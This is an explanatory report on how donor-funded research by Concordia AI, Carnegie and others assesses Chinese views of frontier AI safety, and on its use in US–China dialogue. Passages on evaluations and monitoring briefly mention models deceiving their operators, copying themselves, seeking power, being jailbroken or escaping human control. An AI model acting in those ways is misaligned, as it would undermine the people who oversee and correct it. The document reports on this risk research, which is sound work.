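# Philanthropy-funded research on Chinese AI safety views and its use in US–China dialogue

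## Who funds this research and what question it set out to answer

Research on Chinese views of AI safety is a small policy field that emerged in the early 2020s. Researchers study Chinese speeches, regulations, technical standards and scientific papers to learn whether scientists and officials in China fear the same dangers from advanced AI as their Western counterparts do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, produce much of this work. Donors who worry about an AI catastrophe fund part of it. People who want the United States and China to negotiate over AI often cite the results. The two governments launched a dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

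### The question around 2020 to 2022

At the start of the 2020s, few people outside China knew whether Chinese scientists shared Western worries about catastrophic AI risk, and even fewer knew whether Chinese officials did. Some evidence existed, mostly in Chinese. In 2021, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised Beijing on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. They summarised possible ways to keep such AI in line with human aims, drew on Western books on the subject, and conceded that the topic got little attention in China.

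Hardly anyone in the West could find an article like that and judge how much weight it carried in Beijing. 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a career guide by Benjamin Todd and Concordia AI founder Brian Tse, described organisations that struggled to find people who knew both China and effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. A 2022 career review, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, ranked building mutual understanding between Chinese and Western actors among the most promising China-related careers. The gap closed slowly, and in October 2023 a Concordia AI executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, still called international understanding of the subject "limited". Concordia AI's staff knew of no earlier attempt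 to map the whole field.

Americans took positions on the question before it had been answered. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalled that after ChatGPT came out, some influential voices described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or would not act on them. (The Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, is separate from the Carnegie Endowment.) Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, heard the same premise at a conference in Berkeley in 2025, including from technical staff at leading AI companies. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that people used it to justify fast development schedules, military partnerships and export controls on chips. Ng and Labenz both doubt the premise, so their accounts are poor evidence of how many people held it, though better evidence of how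 much policy was based on it.

If Americans believe a very capable AI system could escape its operators' control but the Chinese do not, slowing down looks like surrender, because Chinese companies would take the lead and someone would build the dangerous system anyway. If both governments believe it, each has its own reason to be careful, and they can discuss which systems to hold back, how to test them, and how each side could check on the other.

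Shared fear of losing control of AI does not guarantee a deal, because each government may fear even more that its rival will reach advanced AI first, in which case both keep racing. Research therefore has to establish both whether Chinese officials worry and how they rank that worry against economic growth, political control and competition with Washington. The ranking is much harder to infer from a speech.

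### Words and institutions

The research concerns frontier AI risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. This harm can come from misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a weapon, or from loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

The word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", makes this worry harder to identify in Chinese documents. In English, safety work roughly means trying to stop a system from doing harm through its own faults, while security work means guarding the system, or the state, against enemies. A Chinese rule that requires an *anquan* assessment of an AI model could concern hackers, leaked personal data, forbidden political content or a model that escapes control, and often the only way to tell is from the surrounding text.

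Context sometimes shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. In June 2023 Concordia AI co-hosted a forum in Beijing on "AI *anquan* and alignment", which it described in *AI Safety in China #1*. Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, so *anquan* clearly meant safety there. *AI Safety in China #20* summarises an essay on China's national security that offers no such clue. Its author wanted technologies to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", and the translators kept both readings. A researcher who only counts how often officials say *anquan* will find plenty of concern but learn little about whether it is about safety or security.

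Who is speaking matters just as much. The Communist Party leadership sets the overall direction, ministries turn it into policy and programmes, and regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, write and enforce the rules. Academic advisers sit on ministry committees and draft proposals, but have no binding authority. The documents also differ in how binding they are. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, arranged them in layers from binding regulations to voluntary measures.

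Statements from July 2023 show how much these voices can differ. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for human control over AI and for the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, one of seven experts on a science-ministry committee on AI governance, told the same meeting that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Concordia AI took the ambassador's remarks as a hint of concern within the government, and Zeng's as proof only that such worries existed in elite circles. That same month the Cyberspace Administration, the only one of the three with power over companies, issued interim rules for generative AI that did not address loss of control.

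Draft laws by scholars can mislead in a similar way. In August 2023, experts at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published a model AI law that would require developers of the riskiest systems to get a permit, which they could obtain only if they showed safeguards against loss of control. It was a proposal to inform a future law, and Concordia AI noted that the academy had not generally been considered a key actor in Chinese AI policy.

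Talks between the two countries also differ in standing. In official talks, which diplomats call Track I, delegates speak on their governments' instructions, so a joint statement carries the governments' authority. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together scientists, scholars and former officials who speak for themselves. They can raise ideas that official delegates could not, and governments can ignore results they dislike. Some meetings, called Track 1.5, also include serving officials in a private capacity. Unofficial talks are most useful when participants can pass what they hear to people in power. Chinese participants often can, at least formally. Zeng, for example, works at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and advises a ministry. These ties may also make it hard for outsiders to tell a Chinese scholar's own opinion from one that the authorities have approved.

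### The grants on record

The best-documented funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)* puts the grantmaker's total grants across all causes at over $4 billion. Very little of that money went to studying Chinese AI policy.

Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years to the Carnegie Endowment for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in China's AI industry. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* dates that support to March 2022 and records a second two-year grant for Sheehan's work, of $443,732, in April 2025. The second grant came out of a request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI and also covers research on frontier AI companies. The two grants total a little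 over $1 million, or about $260,000 per year of funding, enough to pay for a few people at a Washington think tank.

Neither entry mentions China. The connection is Sheehan, who co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative with Scott Singer. The entries also list no papers, so they do not establish that Open Philanthropy paid for a particular Carnegie study, such as the one by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025).

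An older grant better shows the thinking behind this kind of funding. In December 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $613,380 over three years for Carnegie to study how people in China and India saw the security risks of new biotechnology. According to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the project aimed to find out how Chinese and Indian experts expected the risks to change, how far policymakers were engaged with them, and what experiences shaped their thinking. The AI researchers later followed a programme close to this one, but on AI instead of biotechnology and without India.

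The funder explained that it trusted Carnegie's record in reducing the threat from weapons of mass destruction and liked that Carnegie had centres in Beijing and Delhi. The team included Li Bin, a former Chinese nuclear weapons scientist who had turned to arms control. The funder's main doubt was whether experts in nuclear policy could do similar work on biology, where Carnegie had little expertise. It also wrote that finding ways to engage with China and India on the subject was important to its goal of reducing the risk, so it wanted engagement before anyone had reported what the Chinese and Indian experts thought. The brief entries for the AI grants give no such reasoning, so it is only a plausible guess that they had the same motive.

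Donors besides Open Philanthropy also support this research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, recommended $252,000 in general support for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a group of researchers at the University of Oxford. The institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) describes the lab's goal as reducing global risk from competition between the United States and China, especially where AI is involved. Kayla Blomquist, writing for the lab in an online forum, also credited the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative with supporting the lab's research agenda on AI and great-power competition.

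### What Concordia AI has disclosed

Concordia AI matters more to this field than any other Chinese organisation, but much less is on record about its funding. In the first issue of its newsletter, in 2023, it called itself an independent institution, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". The statement names no funder, so the money could come from foundations, companies, private donors, fees for services or any mix of these. The October 2023 forum post about its report used the name Concordia Consulting, which may suggest fee income, but the name is weak evidence. Concordia AI has not disclosed enough to be described as foundation-funded.

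Concordia has ties to the Chinese government despite its independence from government money. In the 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said that Concordia takes part in national standard-setting committees, advises government bodies and helps leading Chinese AI labs write their safety frameworks. Tse also advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai and belongs to the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to *Brian Tse*, a profile published by GovAI, a research centre where he is an affiliate. These ties give Concordia's staff a view of Chinese policymaking that no one in Washington has, but they also give the staff working relationships to protect. The staff helped bring about some of the developments they describe to foreigners.

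### Larger sums for a think tank focused on competition

The same American funder has given far more to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank whose work stresses competition with China. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* records a three-year grant of $5,149,398 in July 2022, as revised in April 2024. Good Ventures also lists a later three-year grant of $8,324,325. Together, the two grants are about thirteen times what Sheehan's project received. Their stated purpose is "artificial intelligence policy and governance", without mention of China or rivalry.

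In February 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, which accused think tanks with ties to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish line and cast AI as a new arms race. Its example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, another Open Philanthropy grantee. The article argued that senior officials in a position to shape the October 2022 export controls on chips had come from CSET and had earlier spoken and written in favour of using such controls to hold back Chinese AI.

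If the article is right about those careers, people with a settled view moved into jobs where they could act on it. That does not show that Open Philanthropy's money gave them the view, or that the administration would have chosen differently without them. Security-minded critics later made nearly the opposite complaint, that the people who argue for dialogue were under foreign influence.

The portfolio fits neither complaint well. A donor who only wanted to prove that Beijing would make a good partner would probably not have given $13 million to CNAS, and one who only wanted confrontation would have had no reason to fund Sheehan. But the grant records do not show what the donor did want. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could support export controls because a longer American lead leaves time for caution, and support dialogue because the lead may not last. The same person could also choose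 capable institutions and leave the conclusions to them. The grant entries are only one or two sentences long and fit both explanations. The thirteen-to-one funding ratio is a poor guide to the donor's preferences, since the CNAS money supports work on AI policy in general and the Carnegie money supports one project.

A donor can also shape a field without changing any conclusions, by deciding which questions get staff. Foundations that worry about extreme risks pay people to look for Chinese concern about those risks, and people who search a very large body of text for something will usually find some of it. Carnegie has a further interest because its *China AI Initiative* both analyses Chinese AI policy and convenes discussions between the two countries, and Singer runs unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. Such meetings are easier to justify if the other side shares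 the concern. None of this makes the findings wrong, but it is a reason to check how much contrary evidence the authors report and whether they distinguish advisers from regulators.

Even people who evaluate grants find it hard to tell whether the money achieves anything. Labenz, who had reviewed AI safety charities in 2025, told Tse that proposals to improve US–China relations were very difficult to judge. Tse suggested two signs of success: a dialogue takes up urgent topics nobody had been discussing, and it produces a document both sides can accept. A dialogue could show both signs without changing what any ministry or company does.

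## Concordia AI's yearly reports on AI safety in China

Concordia AI publishes a yearly survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, that tries to cover everything Chinese officials, scientists and companies do about frontier AI risk. It is written largely for foreigners, and editions came out in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. In the 2024 edition, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse write that Tse shared the first edition with other guests at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and that his staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. Other researchers later used the first edition as a source list.

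The reports group their evidence by source, with chapters on domestic governance (laws, standards and leaders' statements), international governance (diplomacy), technical research, expert views, company practice and public opinion. They leave out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model from theft. Where the Chinese word *anquan* could mean either safety or security, the reports use "safety/security".

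### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The October 2023 edition was about 160 pages long. Its main finding on domestic governance was that Beijing already had strong tools, including a registry of algorithms and safety/security reviews for some AI services. Regulators did not use these tools against frontier risks, but Concordia thought they could do so later. This finding does not show whether anyone in government wanted to use them that way.

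The other chapters reported mixed findings. At least 13 Chinese labs had done notable safety research in the past year, much of it on training models with human ratings of their answers. Some experts had worried about advanced AI since 2016, but the subject did not become common at China's leading AI conferences until 2023. Companies did little on their own, and the tests they published mostly checked for false statements and toxic language, and rarely for dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons. Concordia found only old or poorly worded surveys of public opinion.

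Seven months later, Zhou, Ng and Tse described "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". They cited China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration (the statement on AI risk from the UK summit), a joint statement with France and upcoming talks with the United States. They were much less optimistic in their chapter on domestic policy. They wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety/security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and that the government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. The state science foundation had made its first call for proposals on aligning large models with human values, but the call offered about $400,000 and only two of its six research directions were about safety.

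In early 2024, the evidence for convergence came mainly from diplomats and scientists, and companies added little. DeepSeek's technical paper on its V2 model did not discuss testing the model's alignment against any safety benchmark. Ant Group, a financial technology company, said that nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, but Concordia could not verify this. The evidence on public opinion was also weak. In one poll, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's development might lead to loss of control, but the sample was unrepresentatively young and the pollsters had not explained what "loss of control" meant.

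### How a paper comes to count as frontier safety

People who cite the surveys often want a number, and the easiest one to quote is the count of Chinese safety papers. For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those that studied frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. Staff then sorted the papers by topic:

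- alignment
- robustness, which is resistance to attacks and unusual inputs
- "systemic safety", which includes misuse in science, watermarks and deepfake detection
- monitoring, which covers tests for dangerous behaviour and attempts to explain what happens inside a model

The count averaged nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven, for a total of roughly 130.

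To identify "key research groups", Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since senior researchers are usually listed last. A group qualified if one of its members appeared in those positions on at least three papers. Under this rule, the list shrank from 13 groups to 11, even though the number of papers had more than doubled. Concordia attributed the decline to the rule being stricter than before. It dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

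"Chinese" also has a loose meaning here. One of the 11 groups was at ByteDance, whose counted safety research came from staff in the United States, and another was at Microsoft Research Asia.

| Edition | Papers on frontier safety | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 6 a month (figure from the 2024 edition) | 13 |
| May 2024 | nearly 15 a month | 11 |
| 2025 | about 36 in June 2025 (figure from the 2026 edition) | about 31 |
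| July 2026 | 57 in April 2026 | 28 |

The group figure for 2025 comes from Tse, who told The Cognitive Revolution that the survey had documented around 31 groups with "a few papers" each on AI safety, most of them in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. The 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The group counts do not show a trend, because Concordia changed its criteria for including groups at least once. The monthly paper counts are better evidence of growth, since they rose from 36 to 57 in ten months, but a comparison of two single months is weak evidence. The figures also do not show whether safety's share of Chinese AI research increased, because that research was growing too.

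The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. The 2024 edition gives no count under a narrower definition, but it describes about two dozen papers individually. On a strict reading, around five of them deal directly with weapons-related misuse or loss of control, including a study of misuse in chemistry, a test for power-seeking in language models and work on how a weaker system could correct a stronger one. The rest cover subjects such as watermarks on AI text, attacks on chatbots and the alignment of models across languages. If the whole dataset had the same proportions, about three of the 15 papers a month would count as safety research on the strict reading.

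That estimate is rough because those papers were chosen for being notable. A reader who counts resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) as protection against misuse would get a much higher number. A broader definition would also raise the total, because Concordia excluded many safety papers on smaller models. The growth within the 2024 edition is still good evidence of rising interest, since the same rule applied to both periods, but it is much weaker evidence that 15 teams a month were working on how to keep control of a very capable AI.

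Concordia also tried to judge quality. In 8 of the 11 groups, a senior author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or had appeared on a Stanford list of the most-cited scientists. Zhou, Ng and Tse inferred that the groups' future safety work was "likely to be high quality", but acknowledged that the measures were incomplete and slow to reflect new developments. Most of the honours were probably for other work, so they show that able researchers had taken up AI safety but give little evidence of what they had achieved in it.

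According to EconoTimes, 20 of the 28 groups were at universities by 2026, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, had co-written about one paper in ten. A professor's paper on deceptive models shows that the professor is concerned, but it doesn't necessarily change what Alibaba or DeepSeek releases.

### Concordia's part in what it describes

Shanghai AI Lab is also one of Concordia's partners. In 2025 the two published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to how developers should identify and limit severe risks from general-purpose AI. A later technical report, to which Concordia's staff contributed, tested more than 20 models in seven areas. Some areas involved misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and others involved loss of control, such as deception and a model's ability to copy itself. The report set preliminary "yellow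 lines" and "red lines" to give early warning of danger. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added ways to reduce the risks and called AI safety "a global public good".

Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national standards group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". That summer, Concordia featured Zhou among the speakers from its own safety forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, along with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The lab's papers, the framework, the standards group and the forum are therefore signs of concern at one Chinese institution rather than four, and Concordia helped to produce two of these signs.

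The 2024 edition has a smaller example. It rates one committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body, as the most active of the alliance's groups on frontier safety. That committee had picked Concordia as its deputy chief expert, so Concordia was assessing a body that it advised. The judgement may well be right, and the report also criticises the committee's safety benchmark for dealing mainly with forbidden content and data security.

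Concordia is open about these ties. In a slide on conflicts of interest, it disclosed consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said none of the money was connected with the report. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* explained that the newsletter was late in early 2025 partly because staff had been taking part in the AI summit in France, and then reported on the summit.

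Disclosure does not change the fact that Concordia's standing abroad depends partly on there being progress in China to report.

### The monitoring platform's results

Concordia also tests models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives Chinese and Western models a "Risk Index" for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. An early set of results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reported that the highest index that any model had reached rose over a year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. Because a record high cannot fall and reflects only the riskiest models, these figures do not measure the risk of a typical model.

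The scores did not divide neatly by country. Scores for the American GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those for three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control, where Concordia reported no such decline. Scores for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risks, while those for Grok, an American model, rose most sharply on loss of control. Models that reason step by step before answering were far more capable than the others but about equally safe.

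In May 2026 Concordia AI published first-quarter results under a headline that misuse safeguards were improving "while loss-of-control safety stagnates". It launched a second version of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain some of the increase, so the August figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

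The split in the May results matters to the argument for talks. Companies have ordinary reasons to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, since customers and regulators would object, and developers can train a model on examples of requests to refuse. Deception of a model's operators is harder to test for, and few customers would notice it. Developers can therefore make progress on misuse without fearing loss of control, the fear that advocates of US–China cooperation most need both sides to share. The platform covers models from both countries, so the stagnation does not prove that Chinese developers care less than American ones.

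### Brian Tse's case for cooperation

Tse made the argument to American readers in a Time article, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", and at greater length in his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He first cites the Chinese leadership. In 2024 the Third Plenum, one of the Communist Party's most important meetings, called for an oversight system to ensure AI safety and treated it as a matter of public safety. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. That April Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, that AI could bring unprecedented risks. The official summary of the session described monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and covered safety in more detail than the leadership's earlier statements had.

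Tse said such statements matter more in China than an American listener might assume, because local officials study them to learn the leadership's priorities, and investors and companies watch them closely. He admitted that officials and companies may interpret them differently.

Tse also concluded that China is racing to put AI to use throughout its economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, covers the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products, work, public administration and international cooperation, but does not mention general intelligence or superintelligence. If he is right, Americans who speed up because China "will never slow down" have misread its goals, and the two countries could work on shared red lines, common methods of managing risk and plans for emergencies.

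The argument has persuaded at least his interviewer, Nathan Labenz. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Labenz described spending two weeks in the country in July 2026 and devoted the two-and-a-half-hour episode to rebutting what he called the "but China" reply to American AI policy proposals.

If, as the "AI Plus" evidence suggests, the Chinese government does not expect general intelligence soon, it has less reason to race for it but also less reason to fear losing control of it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* had described a similar view at a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought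 this unlikely in the near term. A think tank does not set policy, but its ranking shows how much weight it gave this risk relative to others, which Tse's list of high-level statements does not show.

Legislation had also moved slowly. Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China #21* that the government's plans for 2025 kept an AI law on the agenda without making it a priority. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, Xi told Donald Trump at a meeting in 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, but the American side did not acknowledge having discussed AI. Tse's evidence is almost entirely about the Chinese government, while coordination also requires a willing American one.

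More recent evidence supports his view more strongly. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. The 2023 rules for generative AI had not addressed loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletters that autumn also reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and steps to curb cyber offence in the Kimi models. These actions by a regulator and by companies are stronger evidence than another speech would be.

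But Chinese companies still rarely published safety test results, according to a count by the California research firm SemiAnalysis. It looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and just nine had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. Companies may have tested in private, and Chinese rules require tests before consumer products go on sale. The count also includes years when hardly anyone published such results. Even so, foreigners cannot rely on results they never see, and any agreement on shared red lines would need some kind of test results that they can see.

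This evidence supports the first half of Tse's claim better than the second. China regulates AI, and its leaders list AI among national dangers, which refutes the view that Beijing does not care about AI safety. But the evidence does not show that Beijing would give up an advantage to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### What a Beijing-based organisation can say

In October 2026, Concordia's staff visited OpenAI in San Francisco to brief employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that Tse and Ng said their US meetings also covered international coordination to slow the development of ever more powerful systems. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. The article gives no answer from Ng.

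Only weeks earlier, in September, American AI leaders had called for a slowdown and China's foreign ministry had dismissed the call as "fearmongering", according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an article for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Concordia's staff can evidently discuss a slowdown abroad, and on the record, even when the ministry has just rejected one. It is unclear whether officials tolerate this because it is harmless or because they find it useful to have someone explore the subject unofficially. Tse and Ng cannot commit the government to anything, and their interest in a slowdown is not evidence that Beijing shares it.

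Concordia also criticises official documents, usually by pointing out what they lack. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 WAIC said that the details and timelines of China's proposed global AI organisation were still vague, and that it was unclear how the government would carry out the action plan released at the conference. The 2024 edition called companies' internal ethics work largely a black box. These criticisms deserve extra trust because they weaken a case Concordia would like to make.

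Concordia's reports offer little judgement on the political purposes of Chinese AI policy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of what the state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Concordia's 2024 report describes rules on "content security" at length but does not discuss whether the state should control what a model may say. Its list of frontier safety research includes a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that tests models for Chinese values such as harmony, which a critic of censorship might see as contributing to it.

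Concordia may have left out free speech and military AI simply because a survey of frontier risk does not have to cover them. But both subjects are among the most sensitive in Beijing, so a reader cannot tell whether Concordia omitted them to keep the reports focused or out of caution. Independent groups in China have other reasons to be careful. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that scarce donations and rules on nonprofit activity push safety researchers towards established institutions. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

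Concordia publishes its lists of papers and policy documents, so a sceptic can check them without trusting Concordia. To find what the lists leave out, someone has to read the same Chinese sources independently, preferably from outside China.

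## Carnegie's reading of Chinese scientists and Party documents

Matt Sheehan is one such outside reader, and Open Philanthropy has supported his work at Carnegie since 2022. He asked whether the fear of catastrophic AI had spread from China's scientists to its leaders, a narrower question than Concordia AI asks. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he concluded that this spread seemed to have begun.

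Sheehan's article presents statements and documents roughly in date order, from a 2021 scientific paper to a decision by Party leaders in July 2024. It contains no survey and no count of papers. The order is part of the argument because it suggests that an idea spread from scientists to Party leaders. But the leaders could have reached the same idea another way, or used the scientists' words for their own purposes.

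### Gao Wen's paper and the 2021 ethical norms

The earliest item is the 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues. They considered an intelligence explosion, in which a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human minds. They wrote that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people take sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan conceded that foreign researchers had long made similar arguments, but the paper interested him because of Gao's standing. Gao directed a major AI lab, was a dean at Peking University, sat on several high-level advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

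According to an interview with Sheehan that Colville (2024) published as *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Gao's Politburo session took place in 2018, three years before the paper. The session shows only that the Politburo once wanted to hear Gao on AI, and outsiders don't know whether its members ever heard about an intelligence explosion. Gao also did not always express urgency. At WAIC in July 2024, he described general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

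The paper is also weaker on remedies than on warnings. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Substack, calls it "rather meandering". In one of the essay's examples, Gao, Huang and their colleagues propose evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve by mutation and selection, as a feasible way to give machines human values. A paragraph later they call the task extremely difficult and say the only way to do it is to copy a whole human brain in software. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not become a major producer of safety research. The paper is good evidence that prominent scientists knew the argument for catastrophe and would sign their names to it, but not that they had worked out what to do.

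In September 2021 a committee of experts advising the science ministry issued six ethical norms for AI. One was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". For years senior leaders had wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan took that slogan to be mostly about national security and China's control over its own technology. The new wording came closer to the question of whether anyone could control AI. But the norms were soft law from a single ministry and had little force. Over the following year the Cyberspace Administration wrote China's first two binding sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These rules required safety/security evaluations, but their purpose was to catch politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

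The phrase about human control appeared in the 2021 norms, written by a committee chaired by Xue Lan, one of China's most influential scholars of technology policy. Xi used nearly the same words two years later in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Lee reported that Xi also said AI "must be kept under human control" during a visit to Washington in September 2026. This is the clearest example in Sheehan's article of scholars' language reaching the head of the Party. But the phrase is short and general, and diplomats had long used similar language about autonomous weapons, so Xi's staff may have found it elsewhere.

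### Andrew Yao and the route to the leadership

Yao is probably the most important scientist in Sheehan's argument. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, before returning to China in 2004. At Tsinghua he created the Yao Class, a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023.

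That October he and Xue wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, that warned of "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Soon after, Yao signed a joint statement at the first meeting of IDAIS, a series of unofficial dialogues among senior scientists.

Sheehan connected Yao's views to the Party's through a claim about how China makes policy, a subject he had covered in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He argued that company executives dominate many American debates about AI, while Chinese executives are less eager or less able to do the same. In China, professors fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them on policy.

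Scholars helped change a rule in at least one case. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that no developer could meet. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and the final version in July reflected many of them. Baidu and other companies had quietly lobbied for similar changes, so the scholars may not deserve all the credit. The scholars were also asking for looser rules, and officials who want AI companies to grow may be less receptive to requests for tighter ones.

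Sheehan admitted that the last step, from advisers to top leaders, is an inference. When Colville asked what the Party's most senior officials understood about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know". He pointed to a letter in which Xi congratulated Yao on twenty years of work in China, and said he would not be surprised if Yao presented to people at Politburo level, though he had not seen Yao's name linked to a Politburo session. The letter shows that Xi honours Yao's career, but not that he shares Yao's fear of extinction.

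*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that scientists in China generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, but have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not settled its view. Some may talk about safety mainly to join an international class of farsighted technologists. The essay makes a good case that such talk is not all put on for foreigners, since most of the speeches and articles it cites are in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad.

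The scientists disagreed on a remedy. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause work on models larger than GPT-4 for six months, but in 2025 he argued that it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. Zhou wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Any Chinese leaders who followed the debate would have heard much more about investing in safety than about slowing down.

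### From Bletchley to the Third Plenum

By late 2023, Chinese officials were signing statements of such concerns. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, attended the UK's AI Safety Summit, where China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration. Sheehan thought the signature significant but ambiguous. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would exclude them from international rule-making. Signing gave China a place in the international discussions, so its leaders had enough reason to sign whether or not they believed in the risks.

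That explanation works less well for a document in which the Party directs its own officials. In July 2024 the Third Plenum issued a long decision on economic and social policy, with one clause on AI safety. The Party's English translation commits China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

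The difference matters a little, because "oversight" could mean only monitoring and advice, while "supervision and regulation" sounds more like an agency enforcing rules. Both versions translate *anquan* as "safety", so the Party's translators evidently did not read the clause as mainly about protecting AI from enemies, although they were writing for foreigners.

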